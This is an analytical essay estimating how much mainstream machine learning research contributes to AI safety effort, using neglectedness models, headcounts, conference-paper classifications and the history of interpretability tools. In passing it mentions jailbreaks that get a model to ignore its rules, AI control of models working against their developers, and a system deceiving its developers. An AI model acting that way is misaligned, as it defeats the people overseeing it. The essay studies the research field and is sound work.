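# How much mainstream machine learning research adds to the total effort on AI safety

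## What is a stock of research effort, and why does its size matter for AI safety?

AI safety research is work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including systems far more capable than today's, do what people intend, and on preventing them from causing catastrophes. Mainstream machine learning, which is academic and commercial research on learning systems done for reasons other than safety, has many times more researchers. Part of it is capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems perform better at tasks such as writing code or translating.

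Mainstream machine learning and AI safety share tools. Interpretability research develops methods for understanding how an AI system reaches its decisions, for instance by examining features inside its neural network. Training methods shape how a system behaves. In the best known, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs and the developer rewards the model according to their judgements. Evaluations test what a system can do and what it tends to do. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good, lists all three among the technical approaches to safety in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2025). But a company that only wants a chatbot people will pay for also has reasons to want these tools, as does an academic who is curious about neural networks. Anyone who tries to add up the work on AI safety has to decide how much of their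 work to count.

### Direct and indirect effort

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* distinguishes between direct and indirect effort. Direct effort is the work of groups consciously focused on a problem. Indirect effort is work that helps to solve the problem even though the people doing it have another goal, such as making a profit or answering a related question. For example, only a tiny number of research institutes try to prevent the causes of physical ageing. Biomedical research as a whole is enormously larger, and many parts of it answer related questions or produce better methods. Although this research is poorly targeted at ageing, there is so much of it that 80,000 Hours thinks it probably accounts for most of the progress. Counting only the anti-ageing institutes would therefore probably leave out most of the work that leads to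 progress on ageing.

Early estimates of the effort going into AI safety counted direct work, and they were very small. 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) put total funding at well under $10 million a year. Robert Wiblin's 2017 profile for 80,000 Hours gave the often-repeated figure of fewer than 100 people worldwide working directly on how to make AI safe. Wiblin expected spending on safety to reach $9 million in 2017, up from $3 million in 2015, while over 100 times as much went into speeding up AI development. For readers choosing a career, this implied that the easiest and most useful discoveries had yet to be made.

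In a guest post for AI Impacts, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Seb Farquhar also measured the field by its funding, reasoning that money is a little more objective and easier to assess than output. One of Farquhar's tallies, $9.09 million, came with a footnote that excluded anyone working on verification, auditing, transparency and the like "for other reasons". Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) quoted that footnote and argued that the people left out might contribute at least as much, to an order of magnitude, as those counted.

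Direct effort has grown a great deal since. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023) gave about 400 people, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000, and classed three quarters of them as technical researchers. 80,000 Hours later cited a 2025 count of 1,100, which it suspected was too low because it covered only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. Its own guess was a few thousand. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (2026), also from 80,000 Hours, again gives a few thousand, for all the most important challenges from AI combined. The outside field is still far larger than any of these counts. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives 100,000 or more as a plausible number of machine learning and AI researchers.

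### Why anyone counts

People who compare causes count effort because they want to know what one more person would achieve. As Benjamin Todd puts it in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* (2026), the places to look are problems that are big, solvable and neglected. Neglectedness means how few resources a problem already receives. In the 80,000 Hours framework it is one of three factors that multiply together to give the good done by an extra person:

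good done per extra person = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra person)

The last factor, neglectedness, depends only on the size of the existing effort. A newcomer adds 1% to the effort on a problem if 100 people already work on it, but 0.01% if 10,000 do.

This reasoning assumes diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so those who arrive later find less to do that is both easy and valuable. For example, mass immunisation of children is an extremely effective way to improve health, so governments and large foundations already pursue it, and a new donor has less room to contribute. 80,000 Hours adds that neglect is a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons. They may have a good reason, such as the problem being hopeless.

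### From yearly effort to a stock

The scoring table in that framework uses annual spending and current full-time staff, which are both flows, or amounts of effort per year. But research has diminishing returns mostly because people have already made the easier discoveries, and nobody can make those again even if the people who made them have left the field. The relevant quantity is therefore closer to a stock, meaning the cumulative effort up to a given date.

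Economists face the same task when they measure a firm's or a country's accumulated research and development, and they have a standard rule for it, the perpetual inventory method. (Jürgen Bitzer, in a discussion paper for the German institute DIW Berlin, called it the state of the art for the purpose.) It is

K(t) = (1 − d) K(t−1) + R(t)

where K(t) is the stock at the end of year t, R(t) is the new effort in that year, and d is the depreciation rate, the share of the old stock that goes out of date each year. Bronwyn Hall (2007), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, reports that most of the literature uses a constant rate, usually 15%. Take a field that starts from nothing, and measure its effort in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full-time work for a year:

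| Year | New effort, R | Carried over (85% of last year's stock) | Stock, K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 85 | 185 |
| 3 | 200 | 157 | 357 |
| 4 | 400 | 304 | 704 |

Between the first year and the fourth, the flow grew fourfold and the stock sevenfold. If the field had stayed at 100 people, its stock would have levelled off at R/d, or about 667.

The 15% rate may not carry over to AI safety. Hall studies the private depreciation of research, the rate at which it stops earning money for the firm that did it, and that rate responds to competition. A result that every rival has copied may be worth nothing to its discoverer and still be useful to science. But a safety technique can lose its value quickly once nobody builds the kind of AI system it was designed for. The choice of the depreciation rate d is a judgement about how much old work still helps.

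If d is zero and yearly effort has always grown at a constant rate f, the stock is roughly this year's effort divided by f, as Owen Cotton-Barratt showed in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). This approximation holds for small f. The exact multiple is (1 + f)/f, so the stock equals eleven years of current effort in a field growing at 10% a year, but only three years in a field growing at 50%. Two fields with the same staff today can therefore have very different stocks, and the younger, faster-growing one is more neglected.

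### Logarithmic returns

The value of an extra researcher falls as the stock of research effort grows. People usually estimate how quickly it falls by assuming that each doubling of cumulative effort brings the same amount of progress. Cotton-Barratt gave an early statement of this assumption, with a derivation, in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014).

The derivation starts from ignorance. Suppose a problem has a fixed difficulty: a certain amount of work solves it completely and anything less achieves nothing. Nobody knows the amount, even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's approximation is to spread one's belief evenly over a logarithmic scale, from x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, up to y, the most that could be needed. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then

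ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If x is 100 person-years and y is 100,000, each doubling adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 100 to 200 person-years raises that chance as much as going from 40,000 to 80,000.

Written for progress in general, with E for the effort stock and k for a constant that reflects how tractable the problem is, the assumption becomes

progress = k ln E

and the marginal value of effort, the extra progress from one more unit, is the slope of that curve:

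marginal value = k/E

Wiblin guessed that doubling the effort on AI safety would reduce the risk by around 1%, so k ln 2 is about 1% and k is about 1.4%. One more person-year would then reduce the risk by about 0.014% if the effective stock is 100 person-years, and by about 0.0014% if it is 1,000.

An error in E matters more here than an error about how hard it is to make AI safe, even though guesses about the difficulty are terrible. In Cotton-Barratt's model, the answer depends on the upper limit y only through a logarithm, so raising y from 100 times the present stock to 1,000 times lowers the answer by a third. Getting the stock wrong by a factor of ten changes the answer by roughly a factor of ten.

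The essay *Against neglectedness* questions the assumption of diminishing returns by pointing to problems that pay off only when they are completely solved, and gives the design of friendly AI as a possible example. If such a problem takes a fixed and known amount of work, every hour is worth the same. Cotton-Barratt's derivation also assumes an all-or-nothing payoff, but it still yields diminishing returns in expectation because the amount of work needed is uncertain over several orders of magnitude. An early doubling of total effort is as likely to be enough as a late one, but takes less work.

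The essay's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that how steeply returns diminish is an empirical matter and differs from cause to cause. In a large problem with many sub-problems at each level of difficulty, it argues, returns should diminish slowly. Cotton-Barratt did extend the argument from single problems to whole research fields, where returns are logarithmic if the problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude and the hard ones are no more rewarding than the easy ones. *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) then added data on drug approvals, experience curves and the history of research, but these areas have long records, which AI safety did not have. Cotton-Barratt also warned that the approximation can break down near the beginning or the end of a field, and a field of fewer than 100 people is near its beginning. At E = 0, for example, the formula gives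 an infinite value for the first hour of work.

### What happens when outside work counts

Now let D be direct effort, O outside effort, and s the relevance weight, the number that converts a unit of outside work into its equivalent in direct effort. In the simplest case the two just add:

E = D + sO

The true marginal value of a unit of direct effort is k/(D + sO). Someone who counts only D, and uses the same k, will put it at k/D. The ratio of the second to the first is the overstatement:

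1 + sO/D

If there are D = 600 dedicated safety researchers, a number between the 2023 and 2025 headcounts, and O = 100,000 outside researchers, each worth 1% of a dedicated one, then outside work supplies the equivalent of 1,000 dedicated researchers. Counting only the 600, rather than the full 1,600, would overstate the value of adding one more dedicated researcher by a factor of about 2.7.

The result depends almost entirely on s. The last column below converts the factor to points on the 80,000 Hours scale, where two points represent a factor of ten.

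| Relevance weight, s | Outside work in direct equivalents | Overstatement factor | Points on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 17.7 | 2.5 |

80,000 Hours claims reasonable confidence that one problem beats another only when their total scores differ by four points or more, and treats a gap of three or less as a close call. By that standard even the bottom row would not by itself overturn a clear lead, though it could decide a close contest. (80,000 Hours also argues that leaving out indirect effort does no harm, because another factor in its framework corrects for it.)

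These figures are headcounts, but the formula uses stocks. The ratio O/D would be the same with either if both fields had grown at the same rate, but they probably have not. The 80,000 Hours figures of 300 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 imply growth of more than 50% a year, although the two counts used different methods. Suppose direct effort has grown at 50% a year and outside effort at 20%, with 15% depreciation for both. The perpetual inventory rule then gives stocks of about 1,400 and 343,000 person-years. At s = 1%, the overstatement rises from 2.7 to 3.5, because a young field has accumulated less past work relative to its current staff.

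The overstatement would be smaller if returns diminished more slowly. One of Cotton-Barratt's toy examples is a field of 100 problems that researchers work on all at once, where doubling the effort cuts marginal value by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2. If AI safety behaved like that throughout, the overstatement would shrink from 2.7 to about 1.6.

All of this assumes that outside work can be added to safety researchers' work, as in D + sO. Adding them treats 100 outside researchers as interchangeable with one safety researcher, so any work the outsiders do leaves less for the safety researcher to do. This assumption needs to be tested separately. A safety researcher who uses an interpretability tool from an academic laboratory may get more done in a year because the tool exists, and in that case more outside work would raise the value of the next safety researcher.

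## What counts as AI safety work, and how much does the total change with the definition?

Separating direct effort on AI safety from outside effort requires a rule for who belongs in each group. A rule based on employer counts anyone at a safety organisation, while one based on topic counts a paper on deceptive AI systems regardless of who wrote it. Researchers can also be classified by their goals or methods. A large share of the literature counts as safety work under some of these rules but not others, and published totals range from a few hundred people to tens of thousands of papers.

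### Aim and approach

A rule based on aim best fits the distinction between direct and indirect effort, because that distinction also depends on aim. Researchers can apply the rule to their own work fairly easily, since most people know why they chose a project but know much less about what it will lead to.

A definition based on researchers' motives is hard for other people to apply, because they can't tell from a paper's mathematics why someone wrote it. Many interpretability researchers mainly want to know how neural networks work, so on a strict reading they do basic science, which is neither safety nor capabilities research, even if safety researchers use their results every day. Conversely, an engineer may help train one of the world's most powerful models in order to study its dangers, and the training run would then count as safety work. Funders have a further reason to be wary of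 this definition, since applicants will learn to claim the right motives if grants depend on them.

Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024) classifies the research instead of the researcher. (Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with whether an AI system's goals match what people want.) Ngo gives three reasons not to classify research by its effects. First, effects are hard to predict and often mixed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made language models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks. Second, researchers disagree about which effects are good, because people who think alignment is very hard tend to regard most existing work as useless or harmful. Third, most machine learning research would count neither as alignment research nor as work on general capabilities, since it improves performance in narrow domains and is unlikely to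 generalise far. Ngo calls this applications research.

People disagree even about the effects of work by the field's best-known researchers. Some rank Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, among those who have done most for alignment, while others find his work interesting but nearly irrelevant to the problem. Anyone counting safety work by its effects would have to settle that disagreement before deciding whether to include Olah's papers.

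Ngo's own test uses two traits. Alignment research tends to concentrate on a model's worst behaviour, which may be very rare, whereas most machine learning research tries to raise average performance. Alignment research also tends to study cognition, meaning what a model represents internally, whereas most machine learning researchers study how training changes behaviour. Crossing the two gives a grid, with a central example in each cell:

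| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling (training larger models) | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) |
| **Science of behaviour** | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to check) | AI control (preventing harm from a model that may be working against its developers) |
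| **Science of cognition** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability (working out a network's internal computations) | Agent foundations (mathematical theory of goal-directed agents) |

On Ngo's grid, research near the bottom right is alignment research, research near the top left is capabilities research, and there is a spectrum in between. Ngo admits that where he places each subfield is subjective, which makes it hard to use the grid to count safety research.

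If most machine learning is applications research, as Ngo describes it, then most of the 100,000 or more people in machine learning outside AI safety work on things like product recommendations and demand forecasts. A few subfields may have a high relevance weight while the average weight over all 100,000 people stays very low. Ngo considers some published comparisons of the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers very misleading for this reason.

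### One paper, several verdicts

Does a paper on concept activation vectors, a method for explaining image classifiers, count as AI safety research? A researcher using the method picks a human concept, such as stripes, and finds the corresponding direction in the network's internal activity. The researcher then measures how much a shift in that direction changes the network's classification of a picture, for example as a zebra.

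*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) includes a paper on concept-based interpretability among its examples of influential safety work, as a remedy for a lack of monitoring. Under a rule based on employers, the paper counts if its authors work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that appears on lists of safety organisations, but not if they work in a computer science department that isn't on those lists. On Ngo's grid, concept-based interpretability has the right subject, cognition, but falls in the average-case column, which puts it equally far from the alignment and capabilities corners.

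*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classifies a paper on explaining models by what the explanation is for. A paper that gives general insight into how models represent things counts as safety research, even if it studies a toy model. One that explains the decisions of a single narrow model after the fact counts as reliability research, and one that offers explanations to the people affected by a decision counts as ethics. Under a rule based on aim, nobody can classify the paper without asking its authors why they wrote it.

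A single paper like this barely changes the total, but explanation and robustness are large fields, so each of these rules adds or removes many papers.

### Counting people at safety organisations

The 2025 count of about 1,100 people applies the employer rule. Its compiler used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many FTEs each devoted to safety. The technical list has 70 entries, including the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs, Anthropic with 40, METR (a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) with 31, Google DeepMind with 30 and OpenAI with 15. After removing organisations that had closed, the compiler estimated that 620 FTEs worked on technical safety research. About 500 more worked on policy, governance and advocacy.

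An exponential curve fitted to the technical list rises by 21% a year between 2010 and 2025, which probably understates the growth. The dataset has only one staff figure for each organisation, and the curve uses that figure for every year since the organisation was founded, so it counts Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. The same compiler's earlier estimate of 300 technical FTEs in 2022 implies growth of about 27% a year since then.

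If safety research has grown at 21% a year rather than 50%, a field of 600 researchers has accumulated about 2,000 person-years of work instead of 1,400. With outside work weighted at 1% for relevance, the overstatement from leaving it out then falls from a factor of 3.5 to 2.7.

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group on the list, objected that a count like this includes only people at AI safety organisations and misses others who work on AI safety. Many academics work on safety more or less full time without describing themselves that way. Others split their week between testing models on ordinary benchmarks and developing alignment methods, and the count omits them entirely. Chinese groups are mostly missing, including some that do call themselves safety groups. The figures for listed organisations can also be wrong. The researcher put the Center's technical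 staff at about 18 FTEs, while the list gives 10.

The lists also overcount in places. The list of policy organisations gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge 25 FTEs, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. Apart Research appears twice on the technical list, once with 10 people and once with 40. The objector expected the omissions to outweigh such errors, which seems right because the omissions include entire university departments.

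The figures for companies are the least reliable. Olson's Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), gives a rough estimate of their safety staff. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, the estimate was about 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Around 200 of them were at OpenAI, where the 2025 list has 15 technical FTEs and 10 in governance. Six months of hiring can hardly explain that gap, so the two counts probably include different jobs. Mentat points out that the column doesn't define "safety", which could cover alignment research, policy work and the moderation of harmful content.

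Nobody seems to have published a comparable headcount of the whole field for 2026, but the number has probably risen quickly. Research fellowships for newcomers expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than three times the technical workforce on the 2025 list. MATS, one of the most prestigious, reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. Other programmes probably have lower rates, and some people attend more than one. But if only one graduate in five found a full-time research post, the fellowships would add 400 to 500 researchers in a year.

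### Counting papers by topic

Papers are easier to find than people, and a language model can now read tens of thousands of abstracts cheaply. A classification published in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted from 2019 onwards, up to but not including NeurIPS 2026. The model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

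- AI safety, in the sense of misalignment and risks from the most advanced systems
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total, as safety. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers).

The compilers then combined this with the employer rule by searching the papers' full texts for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to the list. In 2026, only 150 (16%) of the 954 safety papers whose text they could retrieve did. They could not retrieve the text of another 45. Safety organisations have published more every year, but most of the growth in safety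 papers has come from elsewhere.

The 16% is a lower bound because the search covered only the organisations on its list, and only the first-page affiliations and the start of the acknowledgements. It would miss a mentor from a safety organisation who was thanked in an appendix, or a grant from an unlisted funder. The starting figure is also weakly supported, because nine papers are too few to establish that half the field once had such connections.

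An organization's count also depends on how papers are attributed to it. Google DeepMind is credited with 107 of the safety papers if one author is enough, but only 42 if its staff must have led the work. Both rules treat a paper as either wholly DeepMind's or not DeepMind's at all, even if it has one DeepMind author and five from a university.

The 804 papers without a known connection matter most for measuring outside effort. They all count as safety research under a definition based on topic, but none do under one based on employer. Some will have come from professors who took up safety out of concern and never needed a safety funder's money, so their work is direct effort. Others will have come from people who noticed that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) were a good subject for a conference paper. Nobody can separate the two groups from titles and abstracts,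 so it would be a mistake to credit all 804 to mainstream machine learning.

### The same papers under two definitions

Silva counted papers in nearly the same way, at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Of the 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, 2,182 were on safety, and their share rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. The share in the three-conference classification rose from 0.7% to 6.1% over the same years.

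Both counts used DeepSeek models and almost identical classes, so their agreement mainly shows that repeating the count with the same definition produces the same result.

Even under one definition, the total depends heavily on how central safety has to be to a paper. Silva's deliberately lenient first pass kept 3,172 safety papers. A second pass removed almost a third of these because safety was only a side note in them. When a model from another company repeated the second pass, for safety and ethics papers together, it made the same decision 85% of the time. But most papers pass, so two models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. A human reader who reviewed the disagreements sided with Silva's model in 29 of 34 cases, so the total is probably about right for this definition, but individual papers near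 the threshold could easily be classified differently.

Changing the definition has a much larger effect. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how often safety and ethics researchers work together, and they defined both fields broadly. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, including workshop papers and demonstrations. They kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to judge whether each one belonged. This left 2,874 papers with only safety terms, 2,959 with only ethics terms and 609 with both.

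Silva found 1,882 papers that both studies covered and that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, and checked where they fell under the narrower definition:

| Class in *Whose Safety?* | Share of the 1,882 papers |
|---|---|
| Safety | 27.3% |
| Reliability and explainability | 31.0% |
| General machine learning | 32.1% |
| Ethics | 9.6% |

Only 27.3% of the papers that one study classified as safety work were still classified that way in the other. The two studies agreed on 81.1% of the ethics papers, where their definitions are close, so the language models are not the main cause of the disagreement on safety. The 27.3% may overstate the agreement, since it comes from Silva's lenient first pass.

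The papers that moved to reliability did so only because definitions of safety differ, not because anyone misread them. They cover topics such as robustness and uncertainty, which older research agendas count as safety. Silva deliberately excludes these topics so that general gains in reliability do not count as progress on safety. Silva explains that the papers that moved to general machine learning use the vocabulary of safety in a different sense. In "conservative" reinforcement learning, for example, the word describes a cautious way of learning from limited data. Including those papers looks more like a mistake than a broader view of the field.

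Silva's paper takes the narrow definition from the frameworks in which leading AI companies set out the risks they will act on, but argues that this definition leaves out racial harm. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black communities. Some research has found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English. The narrow definition counts this research as ethics, even though the filters are themselves a safety measure. The definition is still better for estimating how much work goes into preventing AI catastrophes, but anyone who uses "AI safety" to mean protection from every harm that AI causes needs a different total.

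### How broad should the count be?

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, uses the broadest definition of all. For *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO trained a machine learning model to recognise articles on anything commonly linked to AI safety or security, and ran it over a database of hundreds of millions of articles. It found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, only about 2% of AI research, with 312% growth over the period. The model could only find articles with English titles and abstracts, and ETO warns that it produces some false positives.

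The total of 45,000 articles is about twenty times Silva's, for a period of the same length. Yet it makes up only 2% of AI research, while safety papers make up 3.1% of the papers at Silva's ten conferences, because the two studies use different denominators. The 2% figure implies more than two million AI articles overall, most of which did not appear at a leading conference. A rise or fall in safety's "share of AI research" therefore means little unless the reader knows which research was counted.

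Newer ETO data for 2019 to 2024 list 11,829 safety articles with an American author. That is 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 in all. American output grew by 66% over those years and Chinese output by 365%. The ranking of companies indicates how wide the definition is. Microsoft has 326 articles and IBM 241. Robert Bosch, best known for car parts and household appliances, is in the top ten with 93, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not. Much of this research presumably concerns the safety of vehicles and industrial machines.

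Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that this sort of work belongs in the field. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, then read the 2,783 candidates and kept 383. A paper had to give the need for safe AI as part of its motivation, so they selected papers by stated aims as well as topic. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled examples that make a classifier less accurate. Others covered attacks on models, unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error, and poor monitoring.

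They conclude that AI safety continues a long engineering tradition that includes the safety of aircraft and medicines. They argue that defining it by existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad, has three drawbacks. It may exclude researchers who are committed to safety but approach it differently. The public may think safety is only about extreme scenarios. People who doubt those scenarios may also come to resist safety measures in general.

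These are good reasons to welcome people into a field, but weaker reasons to add all their work together when estimating how neglected one problem is. A method that handles mislabelled photographs makes AI safer, but it may do almost nothing about a system that deceives its developers.

A broad count is fine as long as the relevance weight changes with it. Any inclusion rule already assigns weights, giving each paper it includes a one and every other paper a zero. Someone who starts with ETO's 45,000 articles needs a much lower average weight than someone who starts with Silva's 2,182 papers. If both chose their weights well and allowed for work outside the ten conferences, they would get about the same effort stock. Pairing a broad count with a weight that suits a narrow one overstates the total. For example, someone who treats all 45,000 articles as work on keeping powerful AI systems under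 control will think the problem is more crowded than it is.

### Papers, people and hours

Paper counts are hard to convert into person-years, the unit of the effort stock, because papers take different amounts of work and most authors are not full-time safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller kept 6,442 safety and ethics papers, which have 20,690 authors in total. Roytburg and Miller classed 9,634 of these authors as purely safety authors, but only 1,233 of those had more than one paper in the collection. The other 8,400 or so had only one paper in it over a period of up to six years, and some of them will have contributed a single experiment.

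Two rough conversions give very different estimates of the effort behind the 804 papers with no connection to a safety organisation or funder. If the 620 technical staff of 2025 account for the 150 connected papers of 2026, that is about one paper for every four researchers, and at the same rate the 804 unconnected papers would represent 3,300 full-time researchers. If each unconnected paper instead took three people a fifth of their year, the 804 papers would represent about 480. The higher figure is probably much too high, because safety organisations spend a lot of their time on work that never reaches these conferences. For example, Redwood Research has 10 people working on AI control, according to the 2025 list, but the three conferences accepted only nine papers on that subject worldwide in eight years. The lower figure has no firm basis either, because nobody has measured how long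 the unconnected papers took.

Company research is even harder to convert. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) sorts what three companies have published on their own websites: 59 posts from OpenAI since 2016, 86 from Anthropic since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind since 2023. A language model classified each item as safety or not from its title. The share of safety items fell over time at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. This is thin evidence about how the companies spend their researchers' time. A post on a company's front page is very different from an entry in an index of papers, and Anthropic's trend may only mean that its product teams have started to publish more. The confidence intervals also overlap or nearly overlap, according to the essay's forum version.

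Much of what companies do is never published. The same essay mentions safety researchers at DeepMind who report difficulty getting permission to publish. A team that spends months testing a model before its release may publish a few pages in a report, which a count of conference papers ignores, or nothing at all. Counts of published work therefore miss some direct effort. They also miss some outside effort, because companies keep quiet about training methods that they developed for commercial reasons and that happen to make models behave better. Since both O and D are too low, the ratio O/D could be too high or too low.

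The main counts, with their weaknesses, are these:

| Source | Total | Years | What counts | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 headcount | 620 technical FTEs, about 1,100 in all | 2025 | Work at safety organisations | Misses people elsewhere and most Chinese groups |
| Olson | About 373 staff | 2026 | Safety roles at four companies | Roles undefined |
| 2026 conference classification | 2,328 papers | 2019–2026 | Risks from advanced AI, three conferences | No workshops, preprints or company reports |
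| Silva | 2,182 papers | 2020–2025 | Nearly the same topics, ten conferences | Same gaps; unstable where safety is a secondary aim |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2,874 papers | 2020–2025 | Broad, including robustness and explainability | Picks up unrelated uses of safety terms |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 papers | To November 2023 | Broad, with safety as a stated motive | Few preprints, no forum posts |
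| ETO | About 45,000 articles | 2018–2023 | Anything close to AI safety or security | False positives; English only |
| ETO, newer data | About 56,000 articles | 2019–2024 | The same | As above; total inferred from a rounded share |
| *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* | 378 publications, on safety or not | 2016–2025 | Titles that a model judged to be about safety | Blog posts and papers mixed |

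By the narrow definition, most published safety work is recent. About 75% of the 2,328 safety papers in the 2026 classification date from 2025 and 2026, compared with 43% of all papers at the same conferences. Allowing for older work going out of date therefore makes little difference so far. Depreciation of 15% a year would reduce the stock of safety papers since 2019 by 14%, compared with 29% for all papers. Looking only at the latest papers also makes safety look better supplied than it is, because safety papers were 8.3% of those accepted at these conferences in 2026 but only 4.2% of those accepted since 2019.

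In 2020, Gavin Leech suggested that academics might be contributing as much to AI safety as dedicated researchers. The three conferences accepted only 35 safety papers by this definition in 2019 and 2020 combined, so Leech's argument had to rest almost entirely on research that a narrow definition leaves out.

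## Where did the tools for looking inside AI models come from?

If mainstream machine learning has helped AI safety, interpretability should be the easiest place to see it. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech called transparency (roughly the same thing) the most obvious example of work that matters for both capabilities and safety, and noted that 6 of 11 recently summarised alignment proposals relied on it. Two interpretability tools, sparse autoencoders and probes, have histories long enough to trace. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into simpler parts, and a probe tests whether that activity contains a particular piece of information.

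### Sparse autoencoders

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell University, published a study of the visual cortex, where some cells respond mainly to edges at particular angles. They had an algorithm learn a set of patterns from photographs of natural scenes. It had to closely reproduce each small piece of a photograph by adding together only a few of the patterns. The patterns it learned resembled the edges that the cells respond to. Neuroscientists call this approach sparse coding. Engineers and statisticians use the term "dictionary learning" for the general problem of finding patterns such that each data point needs only a few of them.

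By 2014 machine learning researchers had developed k-sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that learn such patterns while keeping only a fixed number of units active. *SplInterp* (2025), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, cites both the k-sparse work and Olshausen and Field's.

Language researchers then took up the idea because they wanted representations that people could understand. In 2018 Anant Subramanian and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model. In 2021 a group that included Olshausen applied dictionary learning to the internal activity of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) cites seven papers from 2018 to 2023 by language researchers on sparse representations.

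Safety researchers came to the same mathematics from a different problem. A network is hard to understand one neuron at a time, because many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team, at Anthropic, suspected superposition, in which a network represents more features of the text than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* gives safety as the reason to care, since it is hard to certify that a model is safe without knowing why it behaves as it does.

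The team's method writes the activity of the neurons at each point in a text, x, as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction (a fixed combination of neurons, scaled to length 1), and each f is a number, zero or above, for how active that feature is. The autoencoder learns the directions by making the following quantity as small as possible, where x̂ is the sum on the right-hand side above:

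loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activity and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the feature activities, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Suppose two neurons both have activity 3 whenever a text is in Arabic. A dictionary with one direction per neuron can copy this exactly, but it needs two features at 3 each, so the penalty is 6λ. A dictionary with a direction halfway between the two neurons needs only one feature, at about 4.2, so the penalty is about 4.2λ. Training therefore favours the direction that matches the concept.

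Bricken and colleagues say that this decomposition is not new and that the task is mathematically identical to dictionary learning. Their contribution was to make it work on a language model and to check the results. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion data points from a layer of 512 neurons, and found that more data gave features that were easier to interpret. They also devised a way to reset units that had stopped responding to anything. They tried some of the classic algorithms too, but worried that these were too powerful and might recover features that the model itself could not use, which would not matter if the goal were only to compress images.

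The team also ruled out the alternative of building models without superposition. In a simple example, a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and the text comes in four equally common kinds, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds to only one kind, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two kinds, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron with mixed meanings even without superposition.

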